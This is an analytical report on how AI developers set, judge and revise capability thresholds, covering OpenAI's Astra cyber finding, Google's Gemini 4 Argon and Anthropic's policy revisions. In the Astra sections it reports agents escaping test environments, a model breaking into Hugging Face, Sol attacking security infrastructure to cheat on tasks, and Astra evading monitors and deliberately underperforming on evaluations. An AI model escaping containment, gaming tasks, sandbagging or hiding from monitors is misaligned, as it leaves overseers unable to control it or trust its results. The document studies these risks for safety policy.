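The August announcement followed expert opinions and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also told the White House about the delay. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

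The threshold caused only part of the delay. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. Even without a Critical threshold, the company would probably have stopped some work to repair its test environments. The threshold's clearest effects were the pause on Astra work from 7 August and the extra monitoring of the model. Constantin also asks whether OpenAI acted too late, since its agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in three weeks and Astra put more strain on the same kind of containment.

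OpenAI applied a ruling-out rule internally, on a much smaller scale. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The time limit prevents the activity from continuing indefinitely while staff are unsure. A developer could set a similar limit for thresholds, in weeks rather than minutes.

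OpenAI spent August gathering stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score could not settle whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold, because that threshold concerns flaws nobody has found yet and Astra might have seen some of the test's material in training.

Because of this second problem, OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with much less output. Twenty flaws in one piece of software make a small test. If success on one flaw has a correlation of 0.5 with success on the others, the 20 are only about as informative as two independent tasks. But during the test Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported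 and used them in an attack, which is much closer to what the threshold describes than any score is.

Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Opening a file in the browser was enough to let the attack run commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra was Critical. The threshold requires "many" hardened systems, and two arguably don't meet that wording. But these are among the best-defended programs in common use, and a developer that waited for a longer list would have been demanding much more proof than it needed to show that the model was dangerous.

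### Whether the top threshold stopped anything

A threshold can work as a stop, a delay or a condition of release. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* describes the original 2023 rule as barring OpenAI from developing a model any further once it crossed Critical. By 2025 the framework required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Some development of Astra continued throughout August under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August, three weeks before OpenAI decided whether the model was Critical, that the company would eventually release it.

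So the threshold worked as a condition of release, and meeting it took a few weeks, with the release coming 27 days after the first announcement. The formal finding had little further effect, since OpenAI had already imposed most of the restrictions and had restarted the large training run four days earlier. A ruling-out rule should work this way, because the company should already have acted on the doubt by the time a finding confirms it.

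It is harder to judge whether the condition was demanding enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 59% with Astra and over 99% with Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and looks for suspicious accounts, so the figure mainly shows why refusals alone would not have been enough.

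OpenAI also tested whether Astra and Sol would attack systems without permission. It gave them very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried it in none.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its written reasoning. When testers told it to, Astra could sometimes avoid detection by the company's monitors. It could also deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI saw this behavior when testers asked for it, but not in ordinary use, where Astra respected restrictions better than Sol. Still, monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, and a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model can score low on purpose. This will also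 make it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities in later models.

The strictest condition was on access. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners had access to the most advanced functions. Although the threshold finding was correct, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

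This was arguably a success, because OpenAI accepted slower training, heavy monitoring and a narrower product despite strong commercial reasons to hurry. The argument against this view is that OpenAI worked out the detailed safeguards after it had the model, and judged for itself whether they were good enough. In its September announcements, it named no test result that would have stopped it from releasing Astra. A release condition is convincing only if the model could have failed it, so OpenAI should publish which results would block the release of its next Critical model before testing begins.

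### Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber attacks but not its critical level, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google released it with safeguards. In autumn 2026, Google placed tighter restrictions on its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. It withheld the model from the public for the time being, gave it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and offered the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, Google's chief AI architect, said that releasing capabilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach".

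A phased release suits cases of doubt because Google can widen access the next day if it finds that the model is less dangerous than it feared. If it had released the model to everyone and then found that it was more dangerous than expected, attackers would already have had time to use it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved. Google has stronger evidence for its conclusion than Anthropic had with Opus 4.6, because a company can observe how fast its own research is going but must guess more when deciding whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

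The two findings are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose AI does part of the research ten times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |

At 20%, a company could easily find no significant acceleration. But the speed-up grows slowly at first and then rapidly, because the remaining human work limits the overall pace until little of it is left. A developer that relies on end-to-end acceleration may therefore be confident that a model is below the threshold until shortly before the model crosses it. The developer should also track the share of the work that AI does, which gives earlier warning. Google's second finding, which is about this share, is more useful than its first for deciding when to prepare.

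Google's report also covers whether the model recognised its weapons tests or deliberately underperformed on them. Given what happened with Opus 4.6 and Astra, no company should conclude from a low score that a model lacks a capability unless it has made this check.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and slower studies had not settled the question. Anthropic applied safeguards anyway, but concluded that it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same while the risk was uncertain. It rewrote its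 policy partly for this reason.

One objection is that thresholds exist to prompt precaution under doubt. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, and the regulator doesn't first have to prove that it is poisonous. If governments similarly required AI developers to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, ambiguous test results would be the reason to act. On this view, Anthropic's evidence was good enough, and the mistake was to present it as if others were entitled to wait for proof.

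The cost formula explains why both positions have some merit. With M = 100, a probability of 20% justifies installing filters, which are worthwhile above 1%, but not halting development, which is worthwhile only above 33%. Anthropic's own safeguards were affordable, while some of what it wanted from the industry at higher levels would have cost much more. The same evidence can reasonably support the affordable safeguards without supporting the more expensive measures. But this also means that ambiguous evidence shouldn't stop anyone from asking all companies for cheap safeguards.

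Anthropic says that some other companies installed filters against biological weapons similar to its ASL-3 protections, even though no one had proved that a model had crossed the threshold. But governments did not act on the scale Anthropic had hoped for. Ambiguous tests are only one possible reason. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competition over regulation, and clear evidence might have met the same resistance.

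Astra is a partial test of whether one company's doubts can persuade others. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its own guardrails sufficient to prevent the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. So even a company that had long argued for precaution did not follow OpenAI's example. All the frontier companies did sign a letter about "pacing" AI development, but after every major lab had reported cyber incidents. Those incidents probably did more to persuade them than one company's test finding of "cannot rule out". Waiting for incidents is a poor substitute for a threshold, especially in biology.

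Astra also shows that the zone is much narrower for some capabilities. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in 25 days, because a model can attack a real browser in a laboratory and experts can check whether the attack works. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore strongest for biology and fairly weak for cyber, where a company can often settle its doubts by testing for another month before release.

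When doubt will last, a company can still help outsiders by publishing an estimate of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, even as a rough range. "We cannot rule it out" could describe a probability of 3% or 60%, and a government would respond very differently to the two. With an estimate, others could make their own decisions based on how serious they think each kind of mistake would be. Anthropic could also have set a date for reviewing its provisional decision on Opus 4 and named the results that would lead it to lift the protections or make them permanent. Without a review date and stated criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the protections were still in place because of the evidence or because nobody had reviewed the decision.

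## Revising thresholds

A developer that can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on can also rewrite the threshold. Some revision was inevitable, because the companies wrote their first thresholds in 2023 with little evidence about what dangerous models would look like. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. A revision can correct a mistake or remove an inconvenient obligation, and it is often hard to tell which from the new text alone.

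A company can revise a threshold in four ways. Suppose it has promised to add strict filters once a model passes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. It can clarify the wording, for instance by stating that a task doesn't count as passed if the testers gave a hint. It can raise the threshold to 70%. It can change what happens at the threshold, so that a score of 60% leads to more tests instead of filters. Or it can drop the original commitment and promise filters at 60% only if its rivals do too.

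One edit can do several of these things. If the testers had been counting passes with hints, the clarification also makes the threshold harder to reach, as raising it to 70% would.

### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic logs each new version of its policy, usually with a reason. These are the main changes to its thresholds and to what they require.

| Date | Change | Kind | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
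| October 2024 | Autonomous replication leads to more testing, not stronger safeguards | Trigger | The abilities first listed didn't need stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two | Clarification and level | To show which levels need more than the existing protections |
| March 2025 | Stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Dropped commitment | Thresholds don't fall into neat groups |
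| May 2025 | Left sophisticated insiders out of its ASL-3 security standard | Trigger | The threats at that level depend little on theft by staff |
| February 2026 | Turned some of its own commitments into advice for the industry | Dropped commitment | One company's restraint can't keep the total risk low |
| April 2026 | Defined what doubling the pace of AI progress means | Clarification, partly level | Readers could take the old wording in two ways |
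| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Clarification or level | To follow the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Ruled out cases where AI only offsets a slowdown | Clarification, partly level | Steady progress needn't lead to faster progress |

The 2024 change is the easiest to defend. Anthropic said it had chosen autonomous replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It did not simply remove an obstacle, because in the same version of its policy it added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

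The two changes of March 2025 are more mixed. Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two, one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for models that could dramatically speed up progress, which let it attach different safeguards to each. But it also replaced its promise to define tests in advance with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, so outsiders might no longer know the next test before a model was ready for it.

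Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from someone bypassing the model's filters than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it months earlier.

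The one-line explanation in the May 2026 entry doesn't show whether the new wording is stricter. To find out, readers have to check the marked-up comparison that Anthropic publishes alongside the entry.

### The February 2026 rewrite

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, describes the largest revision. Anthropic had called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the measures weren't ready. The new version removed that language. It also made protection against theft by the most capable states a recommendation to the whole industry, though Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

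Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. By 2026 that could easily have happened, so the pause was already conditional. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had still let people believe the promise was binding.

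The rewrite also removed the entry-level research threshold, two weeks after Anthropic reported trouble ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. Only the higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration, was kept. The rewrite dropped the duty to write an affirmative case about the model's own misbehaviour too. A model that had been close to the old threshold was now well below the remaining one, although the model had not changed.

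Anthropic replaced part of what it removed. It added a threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out high-stakes sabotage, which covers much of what the affirmative case addressed. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months that would cover some models used only inside the company, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals and dates. However, reports and goals are weaker than a condition on development, because a company can publish bad news and still continue development.

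### What counts as automated AI research

Anthropic now has two tests for this threshold. The first is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, which Anthropic has revised twice since February, is the doubling of the pace of progress described earlier.

The February version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning. On its website, it described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged some substantive changes.

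The two readings are far apart, as a calculation based on Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) shows. In Anthropic's example, computing and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain in total, and the threshold is an 81-fold gain. Researchers mainly improve the methods. If computing still only triples, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in one. Researchers also need computing for experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. The speed-up in labour therefore has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast.

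If they worked only twice as fast, methods would improve at √2 times the normal pace, and the yearly gain would be

3 × 3<sup>√2</sup> ≈ 14.

A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would have crossed the threshold on the reading Anthropic rejected, but on the reading it chose, the company would be at 14-fold, still far from 81-fold. Anthropic probably meant the chosen reading from the start, since the original text was about "AI progress", but the clarification settled which of two very different thresholds applied.

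The July revision dealt with a more difficult problem. Suppose new ideas have become harder to find, and people would now achieve only a threefold gain a year without AI but still achieve a ninefold gain with it.

| Situation | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | 9-fold |
| Pace people would manage today without AI | 3-fold |
| Actual pace today | 9-fold |
| Pace needed to cross the threshold | 81-fold |

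AI has doubled the pace compared with what people would manage alone, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in succession. But progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and progress may stay steady if other factors keep slowing research down as fast as AI speeds it up. The policy now compares the actual pace with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. In this example the second comparison is stricter, so AI would have to quadruple the pace that people could manage alone to cross the threshold.

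This is sensible for a threshold about speed. But some of the measures Anthropic attaches to the threshold have more to do with who does the work. Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including the AI systems themselves. If AI did most of the research but the overall pace stayed the same, people would understand less of what was happening, and the logs would be just as necessary. Neither test would require them until AI could replace the whole research staff. A separate threshold for the share of research that AI does would fill this gap and be easier to measure.

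The definition also affects other parts of the policy, because Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold. Anthropic has made two commitments that apply only to highly capable models. It must get outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, and it must delay development if it has a clear lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained. When Anthropic changed the definition in April and July, it also changed when these commitments begin to apply, but the changelog does not mention this effect.

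### A threshold met in advance

The new definition took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's next Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public version of the Risk Report put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version said the overall factor was plausibly above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

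The measurement is too rough to settle such a close case. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's later estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from about 1.3 to 3. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed it.

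On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement to a securities filing for the company's planned stock-market listing. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold.

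Both statements can be true, because the policy applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Including "expect" is valuable because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waited for them would act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner points out that the forecasts are among the material Anthropic withheld. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

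The finding commits Anthropic to its own list of measures, which includes ambitious security research, the logs, tests of the model's behaviour and reports with outside review. One of these was largely finished by 6 October, when, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed an internal system for finding ways round its filters against biological weapons, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. The harder measures, such as protecting the model from the most capable state hackers and from the company's own chief executive, are still only recommendations.

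Anthropic weakened the consequences of reaching this threshold nine months before reaching it, so the February rewrite had already determined most of what the November finding would require. Critics tend to watch for a company raising a threshold rather than weakening the consequences of reaching it.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if other companies' released systems are already dangerous enough that doing so adds little risk. According to the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing this, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The reviewer doesn't trust OpenAI to keep the promise but prefers it to silence, and thinks the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

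The clause keeps the threshold the same but changes what happens when a model reaches it. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival still allows a large drop in protection. Suppose safeguards stop 95% of attackers at OpenAI and 60% at a rival. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective, but the share of attackers who get through would rise from 5% to 35%. The rival could then use the same argument to lower its own safeguards. The limit on added risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself estimates how much risk it is adding.

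Anthropic's policy also has two commitments that can only raise its standards. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own work until it can. If a single competitor finds a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. The condition for the first commitment is unlikely to be met soon, because one careless competitor is enough to prevent it.

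OpenAI's 2025 revision also dropped the 2023 framework's promise that qualified independent parties would audit its results. The new framework provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. The reviewer calls this weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had not carried out the audits. Removing a promise that a company was already breaking may not change its conduct, but nobody can hold the company to that promise afterwards.

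In August 2026 OpenAI promised to rewrite its safety framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company considered the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was building. The model that broke into Hugging Face had been running without monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities. That is a good reason to revise the framework, since an actual failure exposed its shortcomings.

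There was also some doubt about who would revise the thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework, which OpenAI disputes. No new version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December. When OpenAI judged Astra on 1 September, it used the existing thresholds and so avoided changing them during an evaluation.

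### The dispute over weakened commitments

People usually defend revising thresholds on the grounds that the early ones were guesses. A company that had to keep a bad guess would spend its effort on the wrong danger and might be reassured by passing a test that no longer measured anything important. Anthropic's experience with autonomous replication supports this argument, as does the July problem, which nobody seems to have considered when the company first wrote the threshold.

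Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's February version, argues in a post about it that a milder requirement makes it easier for the company to be honest about reaching a higher threshold. According to Williams and Freund's summary of the company's reasoning, reaching one under the earlier requirement would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had done so.

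Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose strict safeguards would prevent 80 units of harm, but a company that reaches the threshold would admit it only 20% of the time. The expected benefit is 16 units. If milder safeguards would prevent 30 units and the company would admit it 90% of the time, the expected benefit is 27 units. Strict safeguards are better only if the company would admit reaching the threshold under them more than about 34% of the time.

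Anthropic's declaration in November fits this argument, since the company said it had met a threshold that most of the researchers involved thought its July models had not crossed. But a company that is selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose that it has met a threshold. Another way to get an honest answer is to let an outside body decide. If that body declared the threshold crossed nine times out of ten, the strict safeguards would prevent 72 units. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason to weaken a rule that a company enforces on itself, but it is a better reason to take the decision away from the company.

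Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, especially the loss of the pause commitment, but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and fall behind less careful rivals, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. The second option would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding, and they preferred the third. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying models above a certain level. Competition doesn't explain why it left these out, since it could have made either promise and remained among the leading companies.

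Other critics were harsher in a public statement of 18 November 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the February decision to drop the unilateral commitment to pause. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

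*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, maintains that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but calls for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans its own policy on the pace of development. That policy will restore part of what the company removed in February if it states a pace at which Anthropic will slow down unilaterally, but not if it only recommends a pace to everyone.

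The critics' best evidence is the timing. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it had to meet it, removed the entry-level research threshold just as it became hard to rule out, and redefined the remaining one a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. But timing alone can mislead. If a company releases a major model every 60 days, a revision on a random day has a 47% chance of falling within two weeks of a release, so in a policy with nine versions we would expect several to fall that close by chance. Thresholds also get more attention as models approach them, which leads people to notice existing faults.

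### Judging a revision

Five questions help to separate a correction from a retreat.

1. **How close was the nearest model to this particular threshold?** A revision to the biological threshold means little if the new model is strong only at hacking. The February rewrite does badly here, because it removed the very threshold that Anthropic was struggling to rule out. A company could avoid most of the suspicion by applying looser wording only to models whose training starts after publication, and stricter wording at once.

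2. **In which direction did it move?** The way to find out is to apply the old and new texts to the same models and see whether any of them changes sides. This also catches clarifications that move the level. The direction of the safeguards needs a separate check, since a company can leave the level alone and ask for less when a model reaches it.

3. **What did the company learn?** A new experiment, an incident or a case that the old wording handled badly can justify moving a level. A rival's behaviour can't, because it doesn't change how capable a model has to be to help someone make a weapon. It may justify a change in what the company does at that level, and the company should then say that it is accepting more risk for competitive reasons.

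4. **Who approved it?** At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The same two officials normally decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to order outside reviews, but it has no veto over changes to the policy.

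5. **Can outsiders read both texts?** Anthropic keeps old versions online and publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its recent revisions, though its main policy page lists none for the February rewrite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the thresholds have changed since the previous one. The November finding was less visible, since Zinner found no announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

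California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't forbid weaker standards, require outside approval of the change or set a standard for the justification. It also may not cover the most important revisions. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has a separate document for regulators too, so a company can probably rewrite its voluntary policy without triggering the rule. Legislators could close this gap by applying the rule to any published document that a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to build or release.

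### Whether fixed labels hold better

A fixed label has no level to move, so this kind of pressure shifts to its definition. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act made their definition of "superintelligence" harder to meet within three weeks, while the name of the bill stayed the same. Similarly, Anthropic has called its threshold "automated R&D" since February but has changed the definition twice, and someone who followed only the name would have noticed neither change. If the threshold had been a number that went from 60% to 70%, anyone could have seen the change.

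Labels have an advantage when a company is under pressure to revise its thresholds, because ordinary people can remember them. A company that had promised never to let AI automate its research would find it hard to explain why its AI was now doing much of that research. If it had instead promised to act when progress doubles, it could spend months discussing whether the factor is 1.97 or 2, and few people outside the field would follow.

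Who can change a rule matters more than whether it uses a label or a threshold. A legislature has to vote to loosen a definition in a statute, and opponents can organise against the change. A company can change its own label or threshold as soon as its board agrees. But mistakes in a statute last longer. If California had written Anthropic's 2023 replication threshold into law, developers might still be adding safeguards for abilities that Anthropic decided a year later didn't need them. A law could limit this problem by specifying the harm to prevent and the procedure for changes, and leaving the threshold to be set by a regulator that has to publish its reasons.
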